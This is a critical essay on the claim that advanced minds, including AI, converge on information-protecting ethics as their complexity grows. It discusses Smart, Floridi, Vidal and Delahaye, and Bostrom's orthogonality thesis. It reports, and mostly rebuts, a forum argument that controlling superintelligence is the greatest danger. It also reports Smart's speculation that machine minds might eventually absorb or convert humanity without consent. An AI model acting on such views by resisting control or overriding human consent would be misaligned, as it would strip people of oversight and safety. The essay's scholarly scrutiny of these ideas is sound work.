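# Whether Advanced Systems Develop Convergent, Information-Protecting Ethics in Proportion to Their Complexity

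## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Some writers on the far future hold that a mind or a society grows more ethical as it grows more complex, and that minds that began in very different places arrive at much the same norms. They say these norms protect information, broadly defined to include living species, knowledge, cultures and minds. The idea has long been part of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, where people ask whether an older civilisation would also be kinder, and it now appears in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI).

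John Smart, a futurist, gives the fullest version of the claim. In a 2021 essay on the website Centauri Dreams, he wrote that ethics and empathy grow in leading networks "apparently as a direct function of their complexity". Others hold parts of the view. Clément Vidal and Jean-Paul Delahaye, in *Universal Ethics*, argue that organised complexity has value in itself, and that any intelligent being, human or not, could adopt an ethics built on it. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, developed an "infoethics" that makes information a matter of moral concern. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought that intelligence would converge across the universe because mathematics, physics and logic are the same everywhere. His claim is about intellect, and applies to goodness only by extension. From 1999, the Russian astronomer Alexander Zaitsev sent radio greetings to nearby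 stars without asking anyone's permission because, according to Smart, he believed that whoever could receive them would be morally better than humans as well as more advanced.

Smart predicts what advanced minds will be like. Vidal and Delahaye mostly recommend an ethics that any intelligent being could adopt, which does not imply that every intelligent being will adopt it. Their agreement with Smart is also weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be, because Smart and Vidal founded a research community together in 2008 and Smart helped to edit the volume in which *Universal Ethics* (2019) appeared. Smart acknowledges that "there is little science today to prove or disprove such beliefs."

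### Four claims in one

The thesis bundles together four claims, and evidence for one of them need not support the others.

1. Convergence: advanced agents with different origins end up with similar ethical norms.
2. Content: those norms protect information and the things that hold it.
3. Proportion: the norms grow stronger as the agent or society grows more complex.
4. Scope: the protection covers outsiders and weaker beings, and not only the agent and its allies.

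Convergence can be true while the other parts of the claim are false. This would happen if a few dozen machines, built on different planets and each in charge of an archive, all settled on the single norm of repaying debts to allies, from the crudest model to the latest. Their ethics would converge, but a rule about debts protects no archive, gets no firmer with each upgrade and gives outsiders nothing.

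If the machines' codes in the story conflicted, one machine might forbid anyone to touch a record while another insisted that everyone copy it. If each still protected only the records and record-keepers of its own alliance, and new models did so no more firmly than old ones, only the content claim would be true. Only the proportion claim would be true if every upgrade made each machine more scrupulous about some private taboo, such as never working during an eclipse, and the taboos had nothing to do with one another or with archives. Only the scope claim would be true if one make of machine had always relieved the pain of any stranger who came to the door, however weak, but had never cared whether the stranger's language, books or memories survived.

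Mixed cases are more likely. A machine that guards its own archive and destroys everyone else's protects some information, so it satisfies part of the content claim, but it would be a disaster for everyone else. Most of the comfort people take from the thesis depends on scope, meaning whose information is protected. It is easy to assume, without noticing, that "protects information" means everyone's information.

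Smart distinguishes universal convergences, which appear in every system of a given complexity, from majority convergences, which appear in most. Smart thinks most convergence is the majority kind, and relies on well-built networks to police the exceptions, as democracies police criminals. That may be good enough for human societies, where no single criminal can overpower the rest, but it is less reassuring if one exceptional agent could become too capable for the network to police.

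The proportion claim is hard to judge because "complexity" can mean different things. Smart argued that living systems become more stable and predictable as they mature. A reader named Alex objected that the ageing brain loses connections, so its network becomes less complex as its behaviour becomes more predictable. Smart granted the loss of connections but replied that the point had been about regulatory stability, "a different concept". If the two do differ, it matters which one ethics is supposed to grow with. If complexity means the number of parts and links, the proportion claim is bold and testable. If it means how well a system regulates itself, the claim comes close to being circular, because self-restraint is already part of self-regulation.

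### Three senses of "information"

Claude Shannon, the engineer who founded information theory in 1948, measured information by surprise. A message that had probability *p* of arriving carries −log₂ *p* bits. The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit, and a message that the receiver was certain to get carries none. The measure does not depend on what the message means. If someone hits keys at random on a keyboard with 26 letters and a space bar, each character carries about 4.75 bits (log₂ 27). A character of ordinary English carries far less, because a reader can partly predict what comes next, so a page of random characters contains more information by this measure than a page of English prose.

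In a second, more everyday sense, information is meaningful content. Vidal and Delahaye cite a definition of it as "well-formed, meaningful, and truthful data", but object that it is too delicate to base an ethical system on. If truth is a condition, a mistaken theory contains no information, and neither does a symphony, because it asserts nothing. Meaning also seems to require someone who finds the thing meaningful, and an ethics meant for every possible mind cannot assume a human reader.

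Vidal and Delahaye therefore look to structure that took a long time to build. They measure it by logical depth, which is roughly the time a computer needs to produce an object from its shortest description. A string of random digits is shallow because the shortest program for it contains the digits and prints them. The first million digits of π are deep because the program for them is short but takes many steps to run. Living things, novels and scientific theories are also deep, assuming the history that produced them counts as a kind of computation.

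What a machine does when told to protect information depends on which definition of information its makers had in mind. Suppose it has room for one more file and must choose between an hour of radio static, an accurate telephone directory and the score of a symphony, all of the same length. By Shannon's measure, it should keep the static, because static can't be compressed. If information must be true and meaningful, it should keep the directory, since neither static nor music states any facts. If information means structure that took a long time to build, it should keep the symphony.

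These differences become more serious as the machine gets more powerful. When a library burns, the smoke and ash take more bits to describe, atom by atom, than the paper and ink did, so an agent that valued only Shannon information would not object to the fire and might start it. An agent that valued only true content would save the library but might see no reason to keep a rainforest once it had a full and accurate description. Only an agent that valued structure that took a long time to build would have a direct reason to keep the forest, and even that reason weakens if the structure can exist elsewhere.

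Smart and his allies plainly use "information" in a sense closest to long-built structure, and nobody in this debate wants machines to preserve random noise. But the word's meaning can shift during an argument. For instance, evidence that capable agents gather true and useful data is evidence about content, and does not by itself show that they will spare a forest. Smart (2025), in an essay for the study *Being Human in 2035*, also expects self-improving AI to share our "sentience and complexity protecting" values. None of the three definitions includes sentience, the capacity to feel, and an agent could protect complex things without caring whether they suffer.

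### Information and its bearers

Information, however it is defined, must be held by something, such as a person, a species, a book or a disk, which this report calls its bearer. Protecting information usually goes together with protecting its bearer, because for most of history the only way to preserve what a creature carried was to preserve the creature. Once the information has been copied to another bearer, it can be preserved without protecting the original one.

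Suppose a songbird species lives only in one valley. A laboratory sequences its genome and stores the result in three cities, and then a dam floods the valley and every bird drowns. If the information that mattered was the sequence, none of it has been lost, and an agent whose only norm was to protect that information has followed its norm.

Sequencing the birds saves much less than people may suppose, because a genome leaves out the songs that young birds learn from older ones, the microbes in the gut, and the egg in which a new bird would have to grow. But these omissions are a reason to spare the birds only until a scan is good enough, and the same would be true of a person whose brain some future machine could record in full.

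Smart's own examples raise this issue. In the discussion under the 2021 essay, Smart pointed out that the great extinctions destroyed most species but, on Smart's reading, very little genetic diversity, and called that diversity the network "that mattered most". In an essay for a study of human resilience, Smart (2026) wrote that life's networks have always been immortal, "not individuals, not species". Someone who accepts this can believe that the universe reliably protects information and still expect most of the bearers alive today, a group that includes humans, to perish.

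Vidal and Delahaye give the bearer more protection, but that protection depends partly on how hard the bearer is to replace. They count killing a person as bad because each person is a unique and very deep structure, and they give special weight to the members of an endangered species because no one could recover the species' complexity if it vanished. They also hold that destroying one of a hundred copies of a book is less serious than destroying the last one. Good copying technology would therefore weaken the bearer's protection.

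The distinction would apply to some artificial agents themselves. Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, notes that software which can switch bodies or duplicate itself need not care much about preserving any particular physical version of itself. It would be rash to assume that such an agent would care more about preserving people's bodies than its own.

### Final and instrumental goals

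An agent may protect something as a final goal, which it wants for its own sake, or as an instrumental goal, which it wants because it helps achieve something else. The blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) describes final goals as those to which an agent tailors everything else it does. Bostrom's example of an instrumental goal is filing a tax return. Hardly anyone wants to file one, but nearly everyone does because it prevents trouble that would interfere with what they do want.

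A machine may protect an archive only because the archive serves some other goal. Suppose its one final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, one of Bostrom's examples. It might carefully preserve old surveys of the beach, and while the surveys were useful, no observer could distinguish it from a machine that valued old documents for their own sake. The difference would show once the count was finished. Information-protecting behaviour is therefore weak evidence of information-protecting ethics unless we also know what the protection is for.

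Bostrom's paper contains the two theses that Smart's critics lean on most.

The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with more or less any final goal. It concerns which agents are possible, not which ones people are likely to build.

The instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals, such as continuing to exist, help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The thesis therefore lets an observer predict some of an agent's behavior while knowing almost nothing about its final goals.

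Neither thesis contradicts Smart outright, partly because the two sides measure different things. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and the theses concern individual agents. Smart's claim is about complexity, holds on average, and applies to networks. Networks of minds could therefore tend towards decency and still include a highly intelligent member that is not decent. Smart also relies on a distinction from the 2009 paper *Evo Devo Universe?* between evolutionary processes, which diverge unpredictably, and developmental ones, which converge on predictable results, as an embryo does. Orthogonality describes the range of minds that could exist, while a developmental process, if there is one, would select which of them do exist. The sharp conflict is over whether anything selects among machine minds in this way, and whether it shapes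 their final goals or only their outward behaviour.

### What depends on the answer

Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to pursue. If all four claims held, and the protection extended to bearers and not just to their records, much of alignment would happen without deliberate effort as systems became more capable. The main worry would then be the crude early systems. If the thesis is false, more capable systems need at least as much care as less capable ones, and mistakes with them do more harm.

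*The Superwisdom Thesis*, a post on an internet forum, argues that wisdom will emerge in superintelligent systems whatever policymakers do, and that trying to control such systems is the greatest danger. If people acted on this argument and it turned out to be wrong, they would have given up control of these systems when it was most needed.

Smart makes a more limited claim. The 2026 essay describes AI ethics as "already emerging" in groups of AI systems, but it also describes people retiring systems that serve them badly and using AI systems to audit one another, and it advises readers never to leave a critical decision to a single AI. Smart calls this domestication. It sounds much like alignment, and it makes the thesis harder to test, because good behaviour in a system that people have selected for good behaviour is weak evidence of what complexity would have produced without them.

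Even if ethics rises with complexity, a system could become able to do great harm well before it is complex enough to refrain. In a 2025 essay, Smart forecasts a decade in which "things continue to get worse before they get better", mostly because people will hand over skills and decisions to primitive tools that a few powerful actors control. A temporary decline is compatible with the proportion claim, which is about the long run, but people living through the decline would still need some other protection.

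## John Smart's case that ethics grows as intelligence develops

Smart expects ethics to rise with complexity because of a theory of the universe in which minds, societies and perhaps universes develop somewhat as embryos do. Smart explains the theory most fully in the chapter *Evo Devo Universe?* in NASA's *Cosmos and Culture*, and added to it in a 2012 paper on why advanced civilisations might vanish from view, the 2021 essay on Centauri Dreams, and the short essays of 2025 and 2026.

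### Evolution, development and the goals of complex systems

Identical twins show both kinds of change that Smart distinguishes. Evolutionary change makes their fingerprints and the fine wiring of their brains differ unpredictably, even though they share a genome. Developmental change gives them much the same general build, features and age of maturity. In the NASA chapter, a developmental process also runs in one direction and passes through much the same stages each time, at least on average.

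Most biologists consider natural selection central to evolution, whereas Smart reserves "evolution" for the production of variety and treats natural selection as the interaction of variety and development. This lets Smart call a long-run trend developmental, and so expect it on other planets, without denying that chance governs most of what happens. Smart's rule of thumb is that about 95 per cent of the change in a complex system is unpredictable and about 5 per cent is predictable. The examples come mostly from biology (only a small share of an organism's genes direct the building of its body), and Smart admits to not knowing why the rule should hold. The rule is also hard to apply to a single history, because any trend, including a moral one, could belong to the predictable or the unpredictable share.

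The best evidence for this sort of predictability outside the embryo is convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs independently evolved much the same streamlined body, and Smart expects fast swimmers on any Earth-like planet to do the same, because water resists motion in the same way everywhere. Ethics might also converge if something constrained it as tightly as water constrains the body shape of fast swimmers. Alex, the reader who raised the ageing brain in the discussion under the 2021 essay, asked what that something could be, since people spend much of their thinking on social life, which physics constrains very little. Smart replied that individual choices vary unpredictably within a predictable "envelope". Nobody can say who will commit a crime in a city, but the crime rate on a given block is fairly easy to forecast. That is true, but a group's behaviour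 can be predictable and still be cruel.

In the NASA chapter, Smart proposes that the constraint comes from three basic goals that every complex adaptive system has: to create variety, to adapt and to sustain itself. Smart argues that these goals limit a system's morality more tightly as its intelligence grows, so advanced beings should care even more than humans do about innovation, adaptation and sustainability. Even if this is right, an ethics would also have to specify whose variety and whose survival count. A tumour produces variety, adapts to drugs and sustains itself, and an empire can do all three at its neighbours' expense.

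Smart also draws on the Intelligence Principle of Steven Dick, an astronomer and historian of science. Dick holds that maintaining and improving knowledge and intelligence is "the central driving force of cultural evolution", and that cultures will improve their intelligence whenever they can. This is the closest the theory comes to stating the content claim directly. But the principle covers only what cultures pursue, not what they refrain from doing, so it allows for a culture that adds to its own knowledge by looting another's library.

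"Information-protecting ethics" is best read as a paraphrase of Smart's view, not a quotation. In the NASA chapter, Smart says the main function of development is "information/intelligence preservation", which describes developmental processes in any organism, whether or not it has values. The 2025 essay does concern values, but in it Smart writes about protecting sentience and complexity, not information.

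### Morality as an immune system

To explain why restraint should grow, and not just exist, Smart compares morality to an immune system. Every organism contains cells that could multiply at the expense of the rest, and Smart suspects that any complex collective must likewise develop ethics, empathy and immune defences to keep opportunists in check. As the collective's computing capacity grows, one deviant member can do more damage, so the defences have to grow too.

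There are cases of this in biology. An elephant has vastly more cells that could become cancerous than a mouse does, yet elephants do not get correspondingly more cancer. One likely reason is that they carry about twenty copies of a tumour-suppressing gene, while humans carry one. Elephants acquired those copies because animals with weaker defences left fewer descendants over millions of years, not just because a large body needs them. The comparison therefore applies to a civilisation only if there is a long history of failed civilisations, or at least of failed groups within one.

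The comparison to an immune system is also a problem for anyone who hopes that advanced minds will be kind to outsiders. An immune system attacks foreign tissue, even a transplanted kidney that would save the patient's life, and kills the body's own cells when they become infected.

Smart's example of the necessary failures on Earth is self-domestication, a hypothesis that Richard Wrangham sets out in *The Goodness Paradox*. In this hypothesis, as human groups grew, people killed or drove out the most violent among them, leaving a gentler population. Domesticated animals have smaller brains than their wild relatives, by 20 to 30 per cent on Smart's figures, and Smart thinks that human brains shrank by about 10 per cent in the same way. A reader named Mike doubted that ancient societies reliably killed the wicked rather than slaves and dissenters, and added that decades of searching had found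 no real example of genes for criminality. Smart conceded having been "much too specific" about the date of 15,000 years, but still expected the hypothesis to prove correct.

If it is correct, people became more ethical while their brains were getting smaller. The theory would then have to be that ethics grows with the complexity of the network, not of the individual, and it would give no reason to expect ethical behavior from a single very complex mind that did not depend on any network.

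Another reader, Torque, suggested that technology filters out aggressive species by making self-destruction easier, so they ruin themselves before they can reach the stars. Smart welcomed the idea. Such a filter would remove species that fight among themselves, but not a species that is at peace with itself and merciless to everyone else.

Smart extends his argument from species to the universe. An embryo develops reliably because its genes have been through many earlier generations, so if the universe develops in the same sense, it must have had ancestors too. Smart takes the idea of ancestor universes from the physicist Lee Smolin, who proposed that black holes produce new universes whose physical constants differ slightly from the parent's. Universes that make more black holes leave more offspring, so typical universes should be good at making them. According to the NASA chapter, by the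 mid-1990s Smolin's team had used simple simulations to test 8 of about 20 constants and found our universe well tuned for long life and for black holes. Smart adds selection for intelligence, which is not part of Smolin's proposal, on the grounds that intelligence affects reproduction in all the higher animals and probably does so in universes.

For ethics to emerge from this process, universes would have to reproduce and pass on their constants, the minds inside a universe would have to affect how well it reproduces, and decent minds would have to help it reproduce more than ruthless ones do. The moral conclusion depends on the last requirement, which has the least support. Nobody has observed a second universe, let alone a population of them in which the unethical lines died out. In the NASA chapter, Smart calls the hypothesis a "just so" story and a "self-selected and suspicious fantasy",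 to be treated with caution until someone can evaluate it objectively. Twelve years later, Smart still found little science for or against it.

### The transcension hypothesis

Smart's most detailed ethical argument depends on the theory's forecast of where advanced minds go. Smart observes that the most complex things in the universe have occupied smaller and smaller places, from galaxies to stars to the thin layer of life on a planet, and then to cities and computer chips, while becoming faster and more efficient. Smart calls this trend STEM compression, after space, time, energy and matter, and follows it to its physical limit. The physicist Seth Lloyd has argued that a black hole would be the ultimate computer, because at that density a signal crosses the whole machine in about the time the machine takes to flip one bit. Smart concludes that, perhaps only centuries after reaching a stage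 like ours, advanced civilisations shrink into something like a black hole and leave the visible universe rather than spread through the galaxy. This transcension hypothesis is Smart's answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of anyone else in such a large and old universe.

Smart suggests that civilisations leave in order to meet one another. Time runs slowly near a black hole, so a civilisation there would experience only a short wait while tens of billions of years passed outside and its galaxy merged with its neighbours. In the NASA chapter, Smart estimates that the merger involving our galaxy could bring together from two to two million civilisations. Each would have learned different things, and they would compare their knowledge and perhaps help form a new universe.

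Much of this argument could be wrong. A reader named Brian objected that human history shows as much expansion as concentration, and that people from the edges (Greek towns, Italian hill villages, Britain) repeatedly overtook the dense old centres. Smart mostly agreed and allowed that the original argument was probably too simple. The physics is also far from clear, as Smart accepted when Mike asked whether anything falls into a black hole before it evaporates. An observer hovering just outside a black hole would see the outside world speed up, but one falling straight in would not see the universe's whole future.

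### The argument for a Prime Directive

Smart argues that if civilisations are going to meet, and the meeting is valuable because they differ, they should stay different until then. He derives from this a rule against contact, which he called the No-Broadcasting Directive in 2009. The better-known name, Prime Directive, comes from *Star Trek*, whose crews must not interfere with less advanced societies.

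The argument begins with the premise that no civilisation knows everything. Smart supports it with Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which proves that any consistent set of axioms that is rich enough for arithmetic, and that a computer could list, leaves some statements of arithmetic neither proved nor disproved. The theorem doesn't establish any limit on what a civilisation can know about other subjects, such as chemistry or kindness. But Smart hardly needs it, since any finite civilisation will have explored only part of what there is to know. His argument does need civilisations to be ignorant of different things, because societies with the same blind spot would gain nothing by sharing what they know.

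The next premise is that distance prevents real dialogue. If two civilisations are 100 light years apart, a question and its answer take 200 years, and three such exchanges take 600. Smart cites an estimate, attributed to the physicist Lawrence Krauss, that computing could keep improving at its present rate for only about 600 more years before reaching the smallest scale physics allows. The civilisation that asked might therefore have left before the third answer arrived, so most communication between the stars would have to be one-way.

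If a society that had only just invented radio received an encyclopaedia from a civilisation a million years older, its scientists would probably drop their own lines of enquiry to study the answers, and their successors would build on the sender's ideas. When the two civilisations met, they would have little to tell each other. Smart holds that such messages always have a similar effect, writing in the NASA chapter that one-way communication with no possibility of feedback "must always reduce the remaining evolutionary variability" of those who receive it.

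The ban depends on this claim, but Smart has no proof of it. In 2009 Smart predicted that a future information theory would supply the proof, but by 2021 claimed only to suspect that it would.

Smart's claim that one-way messages always reduce variety is too strong, though isolated populations do drift apart. Alex, who disagreed with Smart about much else, favoured scattering small human colonies through space for that reason. But a virus that leaves a gene in an animal's genome has in effect sent a one-way message, and Smart cites such insertions, by some estimates a tenth of the human genome, as evidence of how richly connected life is. Scholars in medieval Baghdad read Greek geometers who could not answer their questions, and went on to produce new mathematics. A message can close off some searches and open up others, and the balance probably depends on what it contains. A list of prime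 numbers would limit a listener's originality less than a complete set of blueprints would. If one-way messages usually but not always reduce variety, there is a case for not sending blueprints, but hardly for every civilization to stay silent.

Smart concludes that every advanced civilisation will discover the harm and forbid itself to cause it. Civilisations must therefore be free to differ about nearly everything but all agree on the one rule that protects their differences. These requirements are consistent, since people who disagree about religion can agree on religious toleration. But the directive assumes the convergence claim for at least one norm, so it cannot also serve as evidence for that claim.

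The agreement would have to be close to perfect. David Brin, an astrophysicist and novelist who debated Zaitsev at a 2010 conference on the search for extraterrestrial life, has pointed out that a single deviant group is enough to break the silence. If a million civilisations exist and 99.9 per cent of them keep the rule, a thousand are still broadcasting. Smart expects the collective to police its deviants. That may work within one civilisation, but the distances that rule out dialogue between civilisations also rule out policing, and no one can recall a radio signal. Every civilisation would therefore have to restrain all of its own members, which requires far more than the majority convergence that Smart considers typical. Transcension does help a little, because a civilisation would have only a few centuries to broadcast before it left, although it could leave an automatic beacon running.

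The zoo hypothesis, which the radio astronomer John Ball proposed in 1973, has the same weakness. Ball suggested that advanced civilisations know about Earth and deliberately leave it alone. He thought they might still be around but hiding, whereas Smart thinks they have gone. Either idea would explain why we hear nothing, but so would the absence of other civilisations. Smart does make a prediction that could distinguish between these explanations. He says astronomers should find "radio fossils", planets that leak faint signals in their technological youth and then reliably stop, and he expects space-based searches to see Earth-like planets "winking out" within a few decades. Finding a handful of old civilisations that still broadcast loudly would count heavily against his theory.

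Even if every civilisation kept the directive, it would do little to protect many of them. Suppose an old civilisation sees that a young one is about to destroy itself with a weapon it doesn't know is dangerous. A warning would be a one-way message, which the directive forbids, so the old civilisation stays silent. Smart might allow an exception, since a dead civilisation adds no variety, but each exception would make the rule a weaker explanation for why we have heard from no one. The directive protects the variety of knowledge in the universe without ensuring the survival of the civilisations that hold it. If Smart is right, the civilisations Zaitsev hoped to reach may never reply because they are as good as he hoped.

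### Measuring complexity

In the NASA chapter, Smart wrote that future machine intelligences would create, learn from and sustain complexity with an ethical rigour "directly proportional to their own complexity". Taken literally, this means that twice the complexity brings twice the rigour. Ethical rigour has no unit, but Smart discusses a number that might represent complexity, energy rate density, which the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson uses to rank everything from galaxies to computer chips. It is the energy that flows through a system each second, divided by the system's mass. A human brain, for example, weighs about 1,300 grams and runs on about 20 watts, or 200 million ergs per second, so its energy rate density is roughly 150,000 ergs per second per gram.

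| System | Energy rate density (ergs per second per gram) | Compared with human society |
|---|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.5 | one millionth |
| Sun | 2 | four millionths |
| Plants | 900 | about 1/550 |
| Human body | 2 × 10⁴ | 1/25 |
| Human brain | 1.5 × 10⁵ | about 1/3 |
| Human society | 5 × 10⁵ | 1 |
| Modern engines | 10⁵ to 10⁸ | 1/5 to 200 times |
| Intel 8080 chip (1970s) | 10¹⁰ | 20,000 times |
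| Pentium II chip (1990s) | 10¹¹ | 200,000 times |

The ranking looks plausible as a predictor of ethics up to human society, but absurd beyond it. It would make a Pentium II 200,000 times as ethical as the civilisation that built it, and some engines more ethical than people.

Smart replies that energy rate density measures dynamic complexity (roughly how fast a system can learn), not structural complexity (how much organisation it has). Smart adds that computers are still far below us in structure and cannot yet reproduce without human help. This is a fair answer to the objection that a Pentium chip should be more ethical than a person. But it also means that Chaisson's steeply rising curve, which Smart presents as early evidence that machines are the next step in a universal hierarchy, is no evidence that ethics is rising with it. Smart gives no comparable scale for structural complexity.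 In the same chapter, Smart ranks people above chips by calling human consciousness the most "STEM dense" computational platform known, although Chaisson's figures put chips far above people.

The numbers are also less reliable than they look. A rate of 10¹¹ ergs per second per gram equals ten thousand watts per gram, which a chip drawing tens of watts reaches only if one counts just a few thousandths of a gram of its mass. A whole desktop computer weighing ten kilograms and drawing 100 watts would score 10⁵, a little below the brain. Smart also puts the gap between computers and human culture at ten millionfold, not 200,000-fold, apparently because he compares a forecast of 10¹² for future machines with a rounded 10⁵ for society.

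Smart uses the larger figure to suggest that computers might repeat 500 million years of animal evolution in as little as 50 years. The same calculation gives 2,500 years with the table's figure for a Pentium II, and 250 with Smart's forecast for future machines. All three calculations apply a ratio between computers and human society to a period of almost entirely biological evolution.

If ethics depends on structure while learning depends on energy flow, a machine could learn very quickly and have little of the structure that is supposed to restrain it. Smart's distinction keeps the Pentium from being a counterexample to the claim that ethics develops in proportion to complexity, but it makes the early period of machine intelligence look more dangerous.

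### Survivors

Smart often supports this case by pointing out that complex systems hold together reliably as they mature. Alex suspected survivorship bias, in that adults look well regulated partly because embryos with serious defects die early. Smart replied that an organism's odds of survival improve as it matures and that mature regulatory systems add stability of their own, but admitted not knowing which factor matters more.

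A biologist could find this out for embryos by counting the ones that fail. We can't do the same for civilisations, because we know of only one and it has not failed yet. Its historians would find the same unbroken record of survival whether it got through its past crises by growing wiser or by luck.

In the NASA chapter, Smart responds to the general form of this worry, that observers can only find themselves in a history that produced observers. He argues that if universes develop, they are biased towards producing intelligent observers, and any theory of observer bias must take that into account. He then writes, "Let us grant that bias exists and move on." But his argument depends on whether universes develop, which is the point in dispute.

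Smart's way of counting progress makes the difficulty worse. In the 2021 discussion, Smart held that the network is always accelerating at its leading edge and almost always progressing somewhere. Because the second claim only requires progress somewhere, a collapse in one place is not evidence against it as long as there is progress in another.

### How long the protection would last

Smart regards AI as the next developmental stage. In *John Smart*, the podcast host Faggella says Smart's sequence runs from chemistry to biology to nervous systems to digital cognition, with human-level AI as a transition on the scale of the first cells or the first brains. In the NASA chapter, Smart gave two reasons to expect such minds to be friendly. They would emerge as a population whose members police one another, rather than as a single engineered system. People would also have many years to select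 the ones that behaved well, as they did with dogs over some 5,000 breeding cycles.

Both reasons depend on many people controlling how AI develops, but by 2025 Smart expected its development to stay "mostly top down" for the coming decade. A few owners could still run large populations of AI systems, but they would then do most of the selecting and might select for obedience or profit.

Smart wrote in the NASA chapter that machine intelligences would "aggressively enforce the preservation of human complexity", but qualified this with "at least for a time". They would value us partly because we would be the most interesting puzzle they could solve. Once they could predict human thought and behaviour in real time, "there might be little reason left not to turn us into ...". Smart mentions one guess that *Homo sapiens* would disappear within a century of such machines' arrival, but considers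 it too short by at least a factor of ten.

Smart pictures people merging gradually with machines rather than a massacre. People would come to rely on digital assistants that knew them intimately, the assistants would slowly become part of them, and the death of the body would feel like shedding a limitation. Smart (2026) writes in *Posts Tagged John M. Smart* that the change now under way "is not a cage; it is a chrysalis". Most of a caterpillar's body breaks down inside a chrysalis, and someone who willingly went through the human equivalent might call it growth. But Smart also asks whether machine minds that could archive all of the planet's biology would think it morally justified to convert the rest of it. Such minds could pursue the goals of creating, adapting and sustaining without asking for anyone's consent.

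## Information and organised complexity as the basis of a universal ethics

Smart expects advanced minds to protect information, but he never works out in detail what that would oblige them to do. Floridi, and later Vidal and Delahaye, built ethical theories that address this question. Floridi gives a little value to everything that exists, while Vidal and Delahaye give value to things that took a lot of computation to make.

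### Floridi's information ethics

Floridi started from computer ethics, which deals with issues such as hacking and privacy. In *Information ethics*, Floridi (1999) objected that most moral theories study the person who acts or the action itself, and neglect whatever the action affects. Medical and environmental ethicists had already begun to correct this by asking what is good for patients, animals and plants. Floridi proposed extending the question to everything.

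In this theory, an informational object is anything that someone could name and that contains no contradiction. This includes people, rivers and databases, as well as dead ancestors and descendants not yet born. Floridi's example is a chess pawn, which is defined by a set of data, such as its colour and position, and a few rules about how it moves. The piece of wood is only a placeholder that a bottle cap could replace. Floridi calls the totality of these objects, with their processes and relations, the infosphere. He holds that each object has a right to persist and to flourish, although other considerations can easily override it.

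For Floridi, the opposite of flourishing is entropy, by which he means the decay of information, the loss of form, pattern or content. A library fire increases entropy in this sense because it destroys books. In Shannon's theory, by contrast, a source with high entropy produces messages that carry a lot of information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also contrasts Floridi's usage with the older information ethics of Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who meant the entropy of physics. Floridi and Sanders later tried to make the idea more rigorous in *Entropy as Evil in Information Ethics* by ranking states by entropy, so that an evil action is one that leads to a state of higher entropy.

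Floridi's theory has four laws, which he numbers from zero:

0. Nobody ought to cause entropy in the infosphere.
1. Agents ought to prevent entropy.
2. Agents ought to remove entropy.
3. Agents ought to promote the welfare of information by increasing its quantity, quality and variety.

The laws run in order of increasing moral value, and breaking a lower-numbered one is worse. Someone who burns a library does more wrong than someone who never founds one. An action is good without qualification only if it causes no entropy and satisfies at least one of the other laws. Few actions meet this standard (a surgeon has to cut skin), so Floridi also counts an action as good on balance if it leaves the infosphere better off. But he insists that an increase in entropy, even an inevitable one, is "never morally justified". The surgeon's action is then both commendable and unjustified, and it is hard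 to see how a surgeon should act on that.

Floridi illustrates what the theory adds with a boy who enjoys smashing the windscreens of abandoned cars in a dump that nobody visits. Nobody will ever want the cars, yet most people feel that he is doing something slightly wrong, and Floridi argues that the standard theories cannot easily explain why. The boy's fun adds to the world's happiness, so a utilitarian should approve. A Kantian could ask whether he would accept everyone behaving this way, but he might gladly do so. A virtue theorist could worry about his character, but only after assuming that the game is bad. Floridi's explanation is that the boy is pointlessly increasing entropy and failing to respect the cars as the things they are.

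If the owner of the dump crushed the same cars to recover the steel, hardly anyone would object, although the crusher would destroy far more form than the boy does. Floridi can reply that the crushing has a purpose. But then much of our disapproval of the boy comes from his lack of purpose rather than from the destruction of the windscreens.

Terrell Ward Bynum, another philosopher of computing, proposed a related theory in 2006 that he called flourishing ethics. Vidal and Delahaye see in it the beginnings of an information-based ethics that could cover every physical entity in the universe, but they find its concept of information vague because it mostly concerns meaning.

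### Is everything valuable?

Floridi's main argument for valuing everything concerns Mary, a baby born brain-dead. Most people think her body deserves some respect. Floridi argued that theories based on reason, sentience or life can't explain why, because Mary has none of them. He concluded by elimination that her body deserves respect because it is an informational object.

Himma replied in *There's something about Mary* (2004) that there are plenty of other explanations for respecting Mary's body. A religious person may respect it as God's creation, and others may respect it because Mary had begun to develop into a person. Rocks are also informational objects, so that status can't explain why people give Mary a funeral but use rocks for gravel. Floridi allows that life and reason add further value, but any theory can appeal to them.

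Himma also asked what an informational object is. Judging by the example of the pawn, it is a set of statements that describe a thing. Such a set is abstract, like the number two, and nobody can damage it. Throwing Mary's body into a river would leave the set of statements about Mary unchanged. Nobody could then break Floridi's laws. Himma thought that people who want to protect information really want to protect its physical sources, such as documents and disks, because people value knowing things.

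Floridi's reply to a different critic, Bernd Stahl, bears on this objection. In *Information Ethics*, Floridi (2008) rejected the idea that an informational entity is a description of something. On this view, Mary is herself an informational object, rather than having one that corresponds to her. This makes the laws breakable again, since people can be destroyed. It also gives the theory a clear position on bearers. A songbird and a file of its genome are different objects, so drowning the bird is a loss however good the file is.

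This protects bearers more strongly than anything in Smart's work does. But if every bearer is information, then "protect information" means "protect everything", and the word "information" no longer helps anyone decide what to protect.

Brey (2008) similarly objected in *Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?* that if things have value simply as informational objects, they should all have the same value, so a human being would be worth no more than a vat of toxic waste. Floridi answered that everything has at least a minimal value but some things have much more, just as all physical things take up space but differ in size.

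That is a good answer to the charge of equality, but it means the theory needs a ranking. Floridi's 1999 ranking puts responsible agents at the top, because only they can knowingly improve the infosphere. His examples include humans, "full-AI robots", angels and gods. If dignity keeps rising with the ability to improve the infosphere, a machine that could improve it much more than people can would deserve more respect than they do. People would still have some claim on the machine, so the theory supports the scope claim, but their claim might not count for much in a conflict.

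Brey also doubted that respecting a thing shows it has value in itself. For example, your duty not to smash a neighbour's vase is a duty to the neighbour. He suggested rebuilding the theory so that we respect objects for what they mean to or do for someone. Floridi thought this would be a step back towards a human-centred ethics. He preferred to presume that everything has value until someone shows otherwise, and wrote that we should not "fear to respect the universe too much". He pointed out that people once demanded special reasons before granting any value to slaves or foreigners.

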